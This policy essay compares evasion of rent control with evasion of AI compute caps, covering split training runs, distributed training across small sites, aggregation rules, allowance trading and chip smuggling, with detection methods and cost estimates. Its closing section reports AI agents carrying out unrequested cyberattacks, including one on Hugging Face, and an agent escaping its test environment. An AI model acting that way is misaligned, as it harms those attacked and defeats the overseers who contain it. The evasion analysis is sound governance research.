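Limits based on a building's size also reward owners for redrawing the building to stay under them. The clearest figures come from 485-x, a New York tax break for new housing, rather than from rent control itself. Projects with 100 or more apartments must pay construction workers at least $40 an hour, while smaller ones may pay as little as $16.50, according to Columbia News Service's *Developers Exploit ‘99-Unit Loophole’ to Avoid Wage Mandate*. Construction Owners' *NYC developers exploit 99 unit loophole amid housing construction boom* reports that the required share of affordable apartments also rises from 20% to 25% at 100 units, and that those apartments must stay rent-stabilised permanently.

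Developers filed 21 applications for buildings with exactly 99 apartments in the third quarter of 2025, compared with 13 from 2008 to 2023. Bloomberg Government's *New York City Set to See Rise in 99-Unit Apartment Towers* (2025) took both figures from the Real Estate Board of New York, a trade group whose members would gain from a looser rule, but the jump is too large to be chance.

Some developers got under the limit by building less. The Real Deal's *The era of 99 unit buildings has arrived* (2025) describes a developer who planned 99 apartments on a site that would normally hold about 140. Others divided their projects. Columbia News Service found a developer in Brooklyn planning three 99-unit buildings together. According to CRE Daily's *Affordable Housing Drives 99-Unit NYC Projects*, some of these complexes share façades, hallways and amenities, but each part needs its own entrance,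 lobby and lift shafts. Developers pay for the duplication because the wage rule would cost them more. Commercial Observer's *New York’s 485-x Is Teaching Developers to Stay Below 100 Apartments* cites industry estimates that the rule adds 18–28% to construction costs.

An AI developer under a compute ceiling would face the same choice of training a smaller model or dividing the run and accepting some waste. The government would want the developer to train the smaller model, whereas in New York the smaller building meant about 40 fewer homes.

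### How a run could be divided

Training software regularly saves a copy of the model's parameters, and a later job can resume from that copy on different chips. Many chips can also train one model at the same time, as long as they keep exchanging updates. Developers routinely use both methods, and both make it possible to split a run.

A developer could split a training run in three ways. It could rent chips from several cloud providers, so that each saw only part of the run. It could spread the run over many small sites of its own. Or it could present one development effort as a series of separate models, perhaps passing the model to another company partway through.

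The best-known example concerns BLOOM, an open language model that an international group of researchers trained in 2022. A game-theoretic analysis by RAND, an American research organisation, put its training at 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP and noted that someone could in theory hide this as "58 distinct instances" of 10^22 FLOP each. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, quotes the figure in a survey of ways to monitor chips. The arithmetic is a single division:

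5.8 × 10^23 ÷ 10^22 = 58

The calculation gives the number of jobs, 58, but doesn't show whether together they would produce a good model. If they ran one after another, each starting from the last one's saved parameters, the result would be much the same as from a single run. If they ran at the same time in different places, they would have to exchange updates over slow connections, and the model would be worse. BLOOM is also small by current standards. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model would need 3,800 jobs of that size.

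Splitting a training run is much more useful for evading a limit on the size of individual runs than a cap on the share of a company's compute that goes to capability research. A company that may use 15% of its compute for such research gains nothing by dividing a run in two, because both halves count towards the 15%. To evade the cap, it would have to move some of the work to another company.

### Splitting across cloud providers

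A cloud provider rents out chips by the hour, so it can easily estimate how many operations each customer could have done. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that providers keep a running total and check a customer's identity before the total reaches a threshold. Providers would not need to see the customer's data, but if a customer divided a run among several providers, each would see only its own part. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 newsletter post, objected that publishing a threshold for such checks would let people know exactly how small to make the pieces. The post also called it doubtful that anyone could divide a large run very finely, and noted that nobody knew whether a divided run would work across data centres with different owners.

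Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that providers could catch most of this if they pooled their records. Their method has three steps:

1. For each job, compare the total number of operations, the operations per second and the bandwidth between machines with three limits. If any one is over its limit, mark the job as possible training.
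2. For each customer, add up the marked jobs that followed one another, and those that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data.
3. If the combined total or the combined speed is too high, send an inspector.

The limit for a single job has to be well below the legal limit, because several small jobs can together exceed the legal one. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, one proposal is to mark jobs of 10^24 operations or more.

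The proposed speed limit is low enough that training a frontier model without exceeding it would take at least three years, by which time the model would be out of date. At 40% of top speed, about 2,600 H100s could do 10^26 FLOP in three years, so a customer renting more than that would draw attention however it arranged its jobs. Few companies rent so many chips, so the false alarms would be manageable. But for a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, the same reasoning gives a limit of about 26 H100s, and inspectors would have to visit many universities and start-ups.

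Seferis and Fist argue from scenarios and did not test their method on real records. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, and that these providers verify their customers and report large jobs to each other or to a central body. Such reporting is only partly in place, and sharing records between countries would require a political agreement. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, think that splitting across providers would be hard to detect without such reporting, and found that work on customer checks was moving too slowly. The method also adds up jobs by customer, so if two customers were really the same company, providers would have to find that out first.

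Seferis and Fist identify one case that would defeat the method, in which the parts of a model train almost independently and exchange hardly any data. Researchers have reported some success with this kind of training on small models, but it remains untested at the frontier.

Companies can have legitimate reasons to divide a training run between sites. Kryś and colleagues report that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, and Google trained Gemini 1.5, in more than one data centre. The largest runs already need well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households use, and it is hard to find that much power in one place. A regulator that treated every divided run as attempted evasion would mostly catch companies that were short of electricity. It would do better to let companies divide their runs and count the total compute used across all sites.

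### Splitting across small sites

Cloud records don't help if a developer owns its chips. MIRI's proposed treaty is meant to cover such chips with a 16-H100 limit on unregistered clusters. In a MIRI study, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) asks whether a developer could train a large model on many clusters that each stay below that size.

Rahman models a family of methods called DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps on its own share of the data. The sites then exchange compressed summaries of their changes, average them, and resume training from the result. Chips in a normal data centre synchronise far more often, over connections thousands of times faster than the 100 megabits per second that Rahman assumes.

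He measures the resulting loss in two stages:

equivalent compute = operations performed × η

quality-adjusted compute = equivalent compute × χ

Both η and χ are normally between 0 and 1. Rahman calculates η, which covers the losses from training at separate sites, by multiplying several factors. Synchronising less often reduces η by 2–10%, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Compressing the summaries reduces it by about 1%. Averaging many copies causes the largest reduction, from 10% to 85%, because each copy has been trained on different data and their average may be worse than any of them. Another factor applies only if the model is too big for one site and has to be spread over several.

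The second, χ, covers the effect of limited memory. A small site can hold only a fairly small model, so a developer with a lot of compute ends up training it on much more data than is efficient. The same compute would have produced a better result with a larger model.

| Equivalent compute | Sites | Chips | Hardware cost | Quality-adjusted compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (MIRI's ceiling) | 2 | 32 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
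| 10^25 (European threshold) | 34 | 544 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1) | 625 | 31,250 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 (Californian threshold) | 4,706 | 75,296 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

In the second row, η is 0.37 and χ is 0.625. The developer must perform about 2.7 × 10^25 operations to get a model that a well-run data centre could have produced with 6.4 × 10^24, so more than three-quarters of the work is wasted. By Rahman's estimate, reaching 10^25 this way costs about three times as much as doing it in one place.

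The waste grows quickly with scale. Moving from the second row to the third costs 14 times as much but does not quite double the quality-adjusted compute. Rahman concludes that distributed training could produce models as capable as those at the frontier, but that looks optimistic given his own figures. The $3.8 billion network passes 10^26 in equivalent compute, yet its model is only about as good as one trained normally with a fifth of that. He replies that the quality adjustment is too harsh on moderately small models, which developers often prefer because they are cheap to run. This is fair for the models at the top of the table, but the one in the last row received 51 times the efficient amount of training for its size.

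These figures also assume that the developer can wait. An overly long run is pointless because a competitor could start later with better chips and methods and still finish first. At the current pace of progress, the longest sensible run is about four and a half months. Rahman, using a formula from Epoch AI, allows up to 740 days because he assumes that a treaty has slowed progress in chips, algorithms and spending. He says that even six-month runs would exceed the thresholds, though they would produce weaker models.

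The evidence for the larger networks is thin. The biggest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half of MIRI's ceiling. Rahman takes his main efficiency factors from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and extends them to up to 250 times that number. With more cautious values for one factor, the quality-adjusted compute of a 2,000-site network falls by about half. He also assumes that the developer has enough good data, which for the largest networks means tens of trillions of unique tokens.

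### What would stop it

Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work against private groups and against governments. These are his judgements, not test results.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against governments | Burden on everybody else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
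| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

He recommends the first four. Monitoring internet traffic would achieve little, because the sites would need no more bandwidth than many homes have and most traffic is encrypted. Seferis and Fist are more hopeful about detecting data exchange, but they are considering cloud providers, who know which customer's machines are communicating. A government looking for private sites would have to search the whole internet.

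MIRI has already adopted the memory limit. Its draft treaty had defined clusters only by computing power, but some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a small site could hold a larger model than the drafters expected. In MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), Rahman announced that clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory would also have to register. He wrote that this nearly doubles the cost of evasion. In a later paper, he put the increase at about 50% for a model at 10^25 FLOP, with roughly five times as many sites needed for the same quality.

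The change does nothing about the cheapest breach. Each site in the first row of the cost table has sixteen H100s, with exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, so both sites would still be small enough to escape registration. Networking them to train a model together was already illegal under the draft, which treats chips that work together as one cluster, but the coalition would first have to find them. Rahman expects whistleblowers to be effective because a large network needs many technicians, any of whom could report it. Two sites with 32 chips between them might need only a handful of people. A registry of who owns which chips is probably a better defence against an operation that small, and it has to include chips sold before the treaty.

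Splitting a training run looks much harder to hide at the scale of today's leading models. *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, a 2025 article on the AI news site Transformer, cites the compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz. They said that only about a dozen companies owned enough data-centre capacity for frontier training, even counting all their sites. A government could therefore watch those companies' chip purchases. The article adds that smaller data centres would still be too big to keep secret, and that linking them would take large, visible fibre-optic projects.

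Rahman's model needs no special cables, which casts doubt on the last point, but it supports the others. A developer would have to buy 75,000 chips and install them at 4,706 sites without anyone noticing, and Rahman expects purchases on that scale by private companies to be easy to detect. Kryś and colleagues make the related point that these methods change where the compute can be but do not reduce the amount a developer needs.

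Reinforcement learning could weaken this reassurance. It needs fewer exchanges between chips than pre-training, so developers can spread it out more easily. It has also taken a growing share of training compute. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that reinforcement learning's effect on distributed training was highly uncertain.

How easily a run can be split therefore depends heavily on where the limit is set. A limit of 10^26 FLOP applies to few runs, and those are too big to split cheaply. MIRI chose 10^24 to leave a wide safety margin, but the hardware for a run of that size would fit in two ordinary rooms.

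### Adding the parts together

New York landlords could escape rent limits by combining apartments until the law made the old rents carry over to the combined unit. The equivalent for compute is an aggregation rule, which adds up all the operations that went into a model, however its developer arranged them.

The European Union already has a rule against splitting a run this way, for models that stay with the same company. The European Commission treats a model's life as starting with its large pre-training run. Anything the company does to the model afterwards, or has somebody else do on its behalf, counts as part of the same model. A developer therefore can't restart the count by renaming each stage of training. It must estimate the total before the run begins, and if the estimate is below 10^25 FLOP, it must keep checking as the model develops.

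The rule is looser when an independent company modifies the model. The European Commission says such a company becomes a provider with its own duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which is 3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took 9 × 10^24. The law firm Freshfields explains that a company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. Even above that threshold, the company's duties cover only its own changes. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by another law firm, the original developer can't use the one-third test.

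The threshold is this high for a practical reason. Ansari, citing Pistillo and Villalobos, notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% as much compute as pre-training and is far too common for regulators to track. A lower threshold would impose duties on thousands of small firms that had adapted somebody else's model for tasks such as answering customers' emails.

But the one-third test applies to each modification separately. If four unrelated companies each added 30% of the original compute in turn, the final model would have used 2.2 times the original compute, and none of them would become a provider under the test. The Commission could still designate the final model as a systemic risk. If the companies were working together, the exemption would probably not apply. Freshfields writes that when several companies develop a model jointly, the provider is typically whoever coordinates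 them, or else the group as a whole. An inspector would have to establish whether the companies were acting together, which is harder than adding up the compute they used.

A gap like this would matter more under a ceiling, because companies could use it to build a forbidden model. MIRI's treaty narrows the gap with a separate ban on fine-tuning above 10^23 FLOP. But if one company trained a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP and four others each added just under 10^23, the total would be close to 1.3 × 10^24, and the coalition would miss this unless it added up the steps.

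A compute limit would be harder to evade if the running total stayed with a model's parameters when they changed hands. A company that took over a model would have to get its compute history from the previous owner and add its own training to the total, much as a New York landlord must keep the rent histories of apartments he combines. Large firms with contracts and auditors could do this easily enough, but it would be harder for models that anyone can download, since the person downloading may not know the history and has no reason to record further training.

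### Do developers stop just short of the thresholds?

Nobody seems to have counted the training runs just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, as has been done for buildings with 99 apartments. The available evidence doesn't suggest that many developers have tried to stay under the European threshold. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models at the scale of GPT-4 by 2025. Rahman's paper gives figures, some of them estimates, for several prominent models: 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4, 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. None of these is just below either threshold, but four models are far too few to rule anything out.

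A run that stopped at 9 × 10^24 operations would prove little about the developer's motives. Smaller models cost less to serve to customers, and some developers can't get more chips. Commercial Observer likewise warns that housing filings can't prove intent in any one project. The case against New York's developers rests on a comparison with earlier years, when 99-unit buildings were rare. A similar comparison would be difficult for AI, because the compute used to train leading models was growing several-fold a year both before and after the European duties began.

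The figures are also much less precise. Anyone can count the apartments in a planning application, but many developers don't publish their training compute, and an outsider's estimate may not be good enough to tell 9 × 10^25 from 1.1 × 10^26. The European Commission receives figures to two significant digits, but only from companies whose models have crossed the threshold or will, so a company that stops just short doesn't have to notify it. To find out whether developers were clustering just below the threshold, a regulator would need reports on runs well below it. MIRI's coalition would have these because it would monitor every run above a hundredth of its ceiling.

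## Do caps lead to side payments and black markets?

Key money is a lump sum that someone pays, often illegally, to obtain a home at a controlled rent. In the earlier example of a flat let at $600 a month below the market rent, a tenant who stayed five years could pay nearly $32,000 and still break even. The money may go to the landlord or to a departing tenant who can influence who moves in next.

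The same payment can take less obvious forms. A departing tenant may insist that the newcomer buy her curtains for several thousand dollars. Someone who moves away can keep the lease and sublet the flat at a profit, and a broker can charge for getting a client past a waiting list. Swedish law counts an inflated price for belongings as an illegal payment for the lease. The Swedish government inquiry *Hyresmarknad utan svarthandel och otillåten andrahandsuthyrning* (2017) describes a case in which an appeal court applied the same ban to an inspection fee of 500 kronor, about $50.

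### Stockholm's trade in leases

Swedish landlords usually negotiate rents with tenants' organisations, and a tribunal can reduce a rent that is markedly higher than those of similar flats. Rents in central Stockholm are far below the market level, and people who got flats in its most attractive areas had waited nearly 15 years on average. A lease there is therefore worth a lot of money. The appeal court Svea hovrätt wrote in its *Yttrande över betänkandet* (2018) that this way of setting rents encourages irregularities.

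Tenants may not sell their leases, but they may swap flats if they have a good reason, such as a new baby. Sellers disguised sales as swaps. A buyer with no flat to swap could get a contract for one from a dishonest landlord, who would also register him at the address. The police found that some of the flats in these swaps did not exist.

Stockholm's landlords' association surveyed property managers several times about the trade:

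| Year and area | Illegal share of swaps | Price per room (kronor) | Yearly total (kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999, inner city | 40% | 100,000 | 600 million |
| 2001, inner city | 50% | 150,000 | 1 billion |
| 2006, inner city | 50% | 100,000–150,000 | 660 million |
| 2006, outer city | 25% | 75,000–100,000 | 500 million |

These figures are the managers' guesses, and landlords had an interest in showing that rent regulation worked badly. The tenants' union, which supports regulation, commissioned a poll of 1,053 tenants across Sweden in 2017. Only 4.9% said they had ever paid for a lease, and the average payment was about 17,000 kronor ($2,000). But 18% of tenants under 30 in Greater Stockholm said they had paid. The poll probably missed many of the largest payments, because the people who made them had the most to lose by admitting it.

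Court cases give firmer amounts. In 2016, the Svea Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of a man who had taken 400,000 kronor (about $45,000) for a lease and arranged a forged swap application. Sums like this also attracted organised crime. *Svart hyresmarknad*, a 2024 report from the national landlords' association Fastighetsägarna, cites police findings that linked four murders in 2014 to the illegal trade in leases.

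### Why both sides keep quiet

Anyone who sells a lease in Sweden risks prosecution and has to repay the buyer. But to reclaim the money, the buyer has to admit to the payment, and the landlord can then ask the tribunal to end the tenancy. If the tribunal agrees, someone who paid 400,000 kronor for a home would get the money back but have to rejoin a queue of many years. In a 2016 case against two brokers, Sweden's Supreme Court noted that buyers are often happy with the deal and so won't help investigators. The Local, an English-language news site, reports that some people buy leases because a poor credit history prevents them from getting a mortgage.

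A right to repayment is also hard to use when the parties hide the payment inside another deal. In a 1990 case, a tenant gave up a lease and bought a share in a housing association for 550,000 kronor. A valuation had put the share at 650,000, so the discount looked like payment for the lease. The Supreme Court refused to order repayment because the valuation alone did not prove that the tenant would otherwise have paid more.

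New York gives tenants a stronger incentive to report overcharging. They can keep the apartment and recover up to six years of excess rent, or three times that amount if the landlord overcharged them deliberately. The state keeps a register of legal rents that tenants can check. This helps them challenge an excessive monthly rent, which appears on the lease, but helps much less with cash payments. Turner and Malpezzi named New York alongside Cairo as a city where tenants commonly paid large illegal deposits.

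Sweden seems to have had more success with a rule that landlords can check themselves. Since October 2019, both parties to a swap have generally had to live in their flats for at least a year first, and landlords can check this against the population register. Buying a lease also became a crime. The experts Fastighetsägarna interviewed thought the trade in leases had declined, mainly because of the one-year rule, though one, a police specialist, wasn't sure whether there was less of it or his sources had got worse.

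He also suggested that some tenants now earn more by subletting rooms than they would by selling the lease. According to housing-board figures in The Local, the average sublet costs about 65% more than an equivalent flat rented directly. On a legal rent of 8,000 kronor, the tenant would make 5,200 a month, or about 150,000 in two and a half years, and would still have the lease.

Registers help to find illegal sublets, but they also produce many false alarms. One company's software flagged unusual changes of registered address in about a fifth of its clients' flats. Landlords investigated most of these cases and found a breach in only 8% of them. At that rate, the whole country would have about 32,000 illegal lettings a year, roughly half of what landlords estimated in a survey. Checks can find breaches much more often when landlords choose their targets well. The Stockholm housing company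 Svenska Bostäder took back 500 flats, about 40% of those it checked, according to The Local.

### When key money becomes a claim

In Mumbai, where a 1947 law held many rents near their 1940 level, key money is called *pagdi*. A new tenant pays the landlord a large sum and then a token rent. When tenants leave, they sell the tenancy to a successor and give the landlord a share, often around a third. The practice was illegal for decades but very common, and a 1999 state law allowed it. Pagdi tenants are now somewhere between renters and owners.

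Egypt shows how such payments can make rent control hard to end. Under leases signed before 31 January 1996, tenants and then their heirs could stay at rents that hardly changed. *The end of rent controls promises disruption in Cairo*, published in New Lines Magazine, reports that the writer's grandmother still paid 14 Egyptian pounds (about 29 cents) a month for a two-bedroom flat in 2025.

A study of Cairo in 1981, which Turner and Malpezzi summarise, found that official rents were less than 40% of the market level and that side payments made up about a third of the difference. If a flat's market rent was 100 pounds and its legal rent was 40, the tenant paid the equivalent of another 20 in key money and similar costs, and still saved 40. Most of the side payments were for newer homes, so long-standing tenants gained far more than recent ones.

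Egypt's parliament voted in July 2025 to end the old leases, Al-Monitor reported in *Egypt scraps decades old rent caps fuelling eviction fears* (2025). *Law No. 164 of the Year 2025* (2025) ends home leases within seven years. Until then, according to Ahram Online's *Rent classification reignites debate*, legal rents first rise to 20 times their old level in expensive areas and ten times elsewhere, with minimums of 250 to 1,000 pounds, and then increase by 15% a year.

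About 1.6 million households had such leases at the 2017 census. Shawkat and Abd El Razek (2025), in *Reforming Egypt's Old Rent law in light of the constitutional court ruling*, argue that many of these tenants paid key money, or paid to finish a bare flat, in return for a low rent. In their view, this gave the tenants a long-term right to the home that an ordinary renter doesn't have. A landlord could answer that the tenants have already saved more in rent than they paid up front, which is probably true for many of them but not for someone who paid a large sum in 1995. Opponents are still fighting the law in court. In October 2026, a lawyer asked the constitutional court to strike down all of it, according to Vetogate (2026).

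### Who would pay whom for compute?

Under rent control, key money goes to someone who controls a home and must rent it out below the market price. Under a compute cap, developers would still pay full price for their chips, but permission to use them for research would be scarce, and the government would give it out for free. A company that wanted more research compute than it was allowed could pay an outside provider, a rival with unused permission, or someone who decides what counts as research.

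A capped company could pay an outside provider to run its experiments. In the running example, a company under a 15% cap values one more unit of research compute at $5 million a year, while an ordinary unit costs $2 million, so it could gain by paying an uncapped firm $3.5 million to do the work. If the law covered only a company's own chips, this would be lawful avoidance. If the law covered rented chips too, the parties could describe the payment as a purchase of data or a consulting fee, much as a Swedish tenant could hide payment for a lease in the price of a housing share. This could happen under any kind of compute cap, because each leaves some compute uncounted.

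**Unused allowances.** A FLOP ceiling gives companies nothing to sell each other, because every company can already do as many runs below the limit as it likes. A quota for each company could create a trade in unused allowances. For example, a cloud provider with 100 units of compute and no research of its own would have an allowance of 15 units under a share cap. It could run a developer's experiments and report them as its own, much like an illegal sublet.

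**Mergers.** The developer could also buy the cloud provider. The merged company would have 200 units of compute and could use 30 for research. In the example, the extra 15 would be worth about $38 million a year to the developer, so it might pay well above the normal price for a company that has many customers and does no research. Under a FLOP ceiling, the merger would bring no such gain. Legislators could stop this by freezing each company's research allowance at its level before the merger, like New York's rule that combined apartments keep their old rents.

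**Favours to officials and auditors.** If an auditor let the company in the example count five units of research as monitoring for misuse, the company would gain about $14 million a year. It could reward the auditor with more work or a later job, and neither would have any reason to report the other. Egypt's new law creates a similar temptation, because local committees decide which areas are expensive enough to qualify for the twentyfold rent increase.

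The best evidence on auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who checked their pollution. In an experiment that Esther Duflo and three colleagues published in 2013, these auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for smoke particles, when the true figure was 59%. For another group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. False reports fell by about 80%, and the plants cut their pollution. A government could use the same arrangement for compute audits.

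### Smuggled chips

The closest thing to a black market in compute is the smuggling of AI chips into China, which began after the United States restricted their sale in October 2022. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought in about 140,000 chips in 2024, but their range ran from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In July 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. That was about 2% of Nvidia's sales in a quarter.

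A rack with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips cost about $490,000 in China, roughly 50% more than in the United States. That premium is fairly small for banned goods, which suggests that smugglers could get plenty of them. The company in the running example would pay up to 150% extra for compute that escaped the cap, so it would still make a large profit if it bought on a black market with a similar premium.

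American prosecutors have brought several cases. In December 2025, they announced that a Texas businessman had pleaded guilty over the export or attempted export of at least $160 million worth of chips. They said others in the network had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. In March 2026, they charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro Computer. According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought $2.5 billion worth of servers, and at least $510 million worth of them went on to China within a few weeks in 2025. Dummy machines allegedly took their place at inspections.

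Export controls ban chip sales to a country, whereas a compute cap limits what an owner does with its chips. A smuggler has to move heavy equipment across borders, and a Chinese buyer breaks no Chinese law by using it. A capped American developer would already have its chips and would only need to misreport how it used them. The smuggling cases are therefore better evidence about a limit on owning hardware, such as MIRI's rule against keeping more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites, than about a share cap.

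Chinese developers have also got around the controls without smuggling chips. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that in March 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 80 terabytes of training data on hard drives in their suitcases. They used it to train a model on about 300 rented servers. American rules did not forbid this, because nobody had exported a chip to China. A developer under a national compute cap could do the same unless the cap covered compute rented abroad.

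The United States has since opened a legal route for some of this demand. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, an older chip than the B200, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

### Selling allowances openly

A government could also let companies trade their research allowances, as American power stations have done with permits to emit sulphur dioxide since 1995. Suppose two companies may each use 15 units of compute for research. If one would gain $5 million from an extra unit and the other would lose only $3 million by giving one up, both benefit from a sale at $4 million. Total research compute stays at 30 units, and the regulator learns from the price how much a company could earn by cheating.

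Letting companies trade allowances removes their reason to disguise transfers, but they would still want to hide compute, since each hidden unit saves the price of an allowance. Open markets also attract other kinds of fraud. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2009 that tax fraud in Europe's market for carbon permits had cost governments about €5 billion in 18 months.

Trading works badly with a share cap because exempt compute raises a company's research allowance. A company with cheap electricity could run pointless exempt jobs just to sell the extra allowance. A fixed national total avoids this problem.

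A more serious objection is that allowances would go to whichever company could earn the most from them, probably the one with the most advanced models. The harm from acid rain depends mostly on total emissions, but 30 units of AI research in one leading company may be more dangerous than 15 in each of two. A legislature could limit how many allowances any company may hold, but a company at that limit would again have a reason to make secret deals.

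Companies that had paid for allowances would also resist a tighter cap, as Egyptian tenants who paid key money resist the end of their leases. Congress anticipated this problem when it capped sulphur dioxide emissions in 1990, and wrote into the law that an allowance was not a property right. Compute allowances could expire every year, so that nobody had much invested in them.

If a government set a quota for each company and banned trading, illegal subletting would be the housing practice most likely to reappear. One company would do research under another's allowance, with payment made through an ordinary-looking contract. Key money paid to a landlord has no close counterpart, because nobody would have to supply chips below the market price. There would also be no overcharged tenant with a right to get money back, so a regulator would have to learn of subletting from employees, rivals or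 its own checks.

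## Do AI developers have the same reasons to evade as landlords?

In a 1968 article, *Crime and Punishment*, the economist Gary Becker treated breaking the law as a decision like any other, in which people weigh what they stand to gain against what they risk. In its simplest form, his condition for evasion is:

gain > chance of being caught × penalty

It covers only evasion, because avoidance carries no penalty.

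A landlord who collects an extra $300 a month in cash for five years gains $18,000. If caught, he would owe three times that, or $54,000, under New York's rule on deliberate overcharging. With a 10% chance of being caught, his expected penalty is $5,400, well below his gain. The state would have to catch more than one such landlord in three to deter him. The size of the overcharge doesn't change that, because the penalty rises in proportion to it.

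The company in the running example spends $200 million a year on compute. Leading developers are much larger, so suppose one is a hundred times as large. Evading a 15% cap completely would be worth $7.35 billion a year to that developer. The fine in the table is the FRONTIER Act's maximum of $10 million a day, charged for a year. The other figures for the developer are invented.

| Case | Gain | Penalty | Chance of being caught that would deter |
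|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord who must repay triple | $18,000 | $54,000 | 33% |
| Developer facing a fine | $7.35 billion | $3.65 billion | None is high enough |
| Developer facing loss of its licence | $7.35 billion | $200 billion | 4% |
| The same, with a 5% chance of a lead worth $2 trillion | $107 billion | $200 billion | 54% |

The landlord's decision whether to evade depends mostly on the chance of being caught. For the developer facing a fine, that chance hardly matters, because it could pay the fine every day and still make a profit. But if the developer could lose its whole business, even a small chance of being caught would be enough to deter it.

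The result in the last row depends on how much the directors expect to gain from a lead over their rivals. If they put the chance of such a lead at 10% instead of 5%, even certain punishment would not deter them if it came too late to take the lead away. In the 5% case, a 35% chance of being caught by a regulator before the lead paid off would be enough to deter the company, because it would lose the payoff as well as its licence.

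Becker's condition treats the company as one person. A landlord who takes cash keeps all of it and bears all the risk, but a manager who falsifies a compute log receives only a small part of the company's gain. Suppose the research hidden by the false log would add $5 million to the value of her shares, and she faces a 5% chance of ten years in prison. Many people would refuse to falsify it, even if the company would profit. Criminal penalties for individuals, like those in the Sanders and Casar bill, may therefore deter a large company better than a fine would.

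### Landlords and developers compared

New York's million or so rent-stabilised apartments belong to thousands of owners, most of whom get no press attention. A cap on the leading AI developers would apply to perhaps a dozen companies, all of them famous. That should make each one easier to watch, but the regulator can also tolerate far less evasion. If one landlord in twenty cheats, the other nineteen still charge the legal rent, whereas if one of four leading developers cheats, it may build the model that the cap was meant to delay.

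The gains also arrive at different times. The landlord's $300 comes every month, and he can stop taking it whenever he gets nervous. Most of a developer's gain from hidden research comes later, when a better model wins customers or speeds up further research. The company would keep what it had learned even if it stopped after six months or a regulator ended the evasion.

A developer could face much heavier penalties than a landlord, but it may have more reason to doubt that they would be imposed. A city can fine a landlord without leaving the tenant homeless, whereas a government that withdrew a leading developer's licence would cut off the customers who relied on its models, perhaps including parts of the government. If the company in the table saw a one in ten chance that officials would impose the $200 billion penalty, its expected penalty would be $20 billion. Graded penalties, such as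 a lower research allowance for two years, might deter better because officials would be more willing to use them.

Rent control also benefits the tenant of every flat it covers. If she saves $600 a month, she has a reason to learn the rules and complain when her landlord breaks them, although the previous section described cases where she prefers to stay quiet. The main benefit of a compute cap would be a lower risk of disaster. Everybody would share that benefit, so no one could point to a sum of money that a company's evasion had cost them.

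### Developers who want a slower race

Landlords have rarely campaigned for rent control, but many of the people whose work a compute cap would restrict have asked for slower progress. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July open letter by employees of AI companies, now has 1,171 signatories, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The letter says that every company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

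Another signatory was Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including one on the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that developers in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

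*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the plan for evaluators a "great idea" and said his company would adopt it, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports their argument that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind. Altman and Brockman also say that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive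 cost", after an agent escaped from its test environment.

A sound economic argument supports taking these statements seriously. Suppose four developers each spend $10 billion a year on research, mostly to keep up with the other three. A developer that halved its spending alone would fall behind, but if all four did so, each would save $5 billion a year and they would stay in roughly the same order. Amodei similarly writes that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice commercial advantage. A rent ceiling offers landlords no such benefit, because a landlord who loses $600 a month is no better off when the landlord next door loses the same amount.

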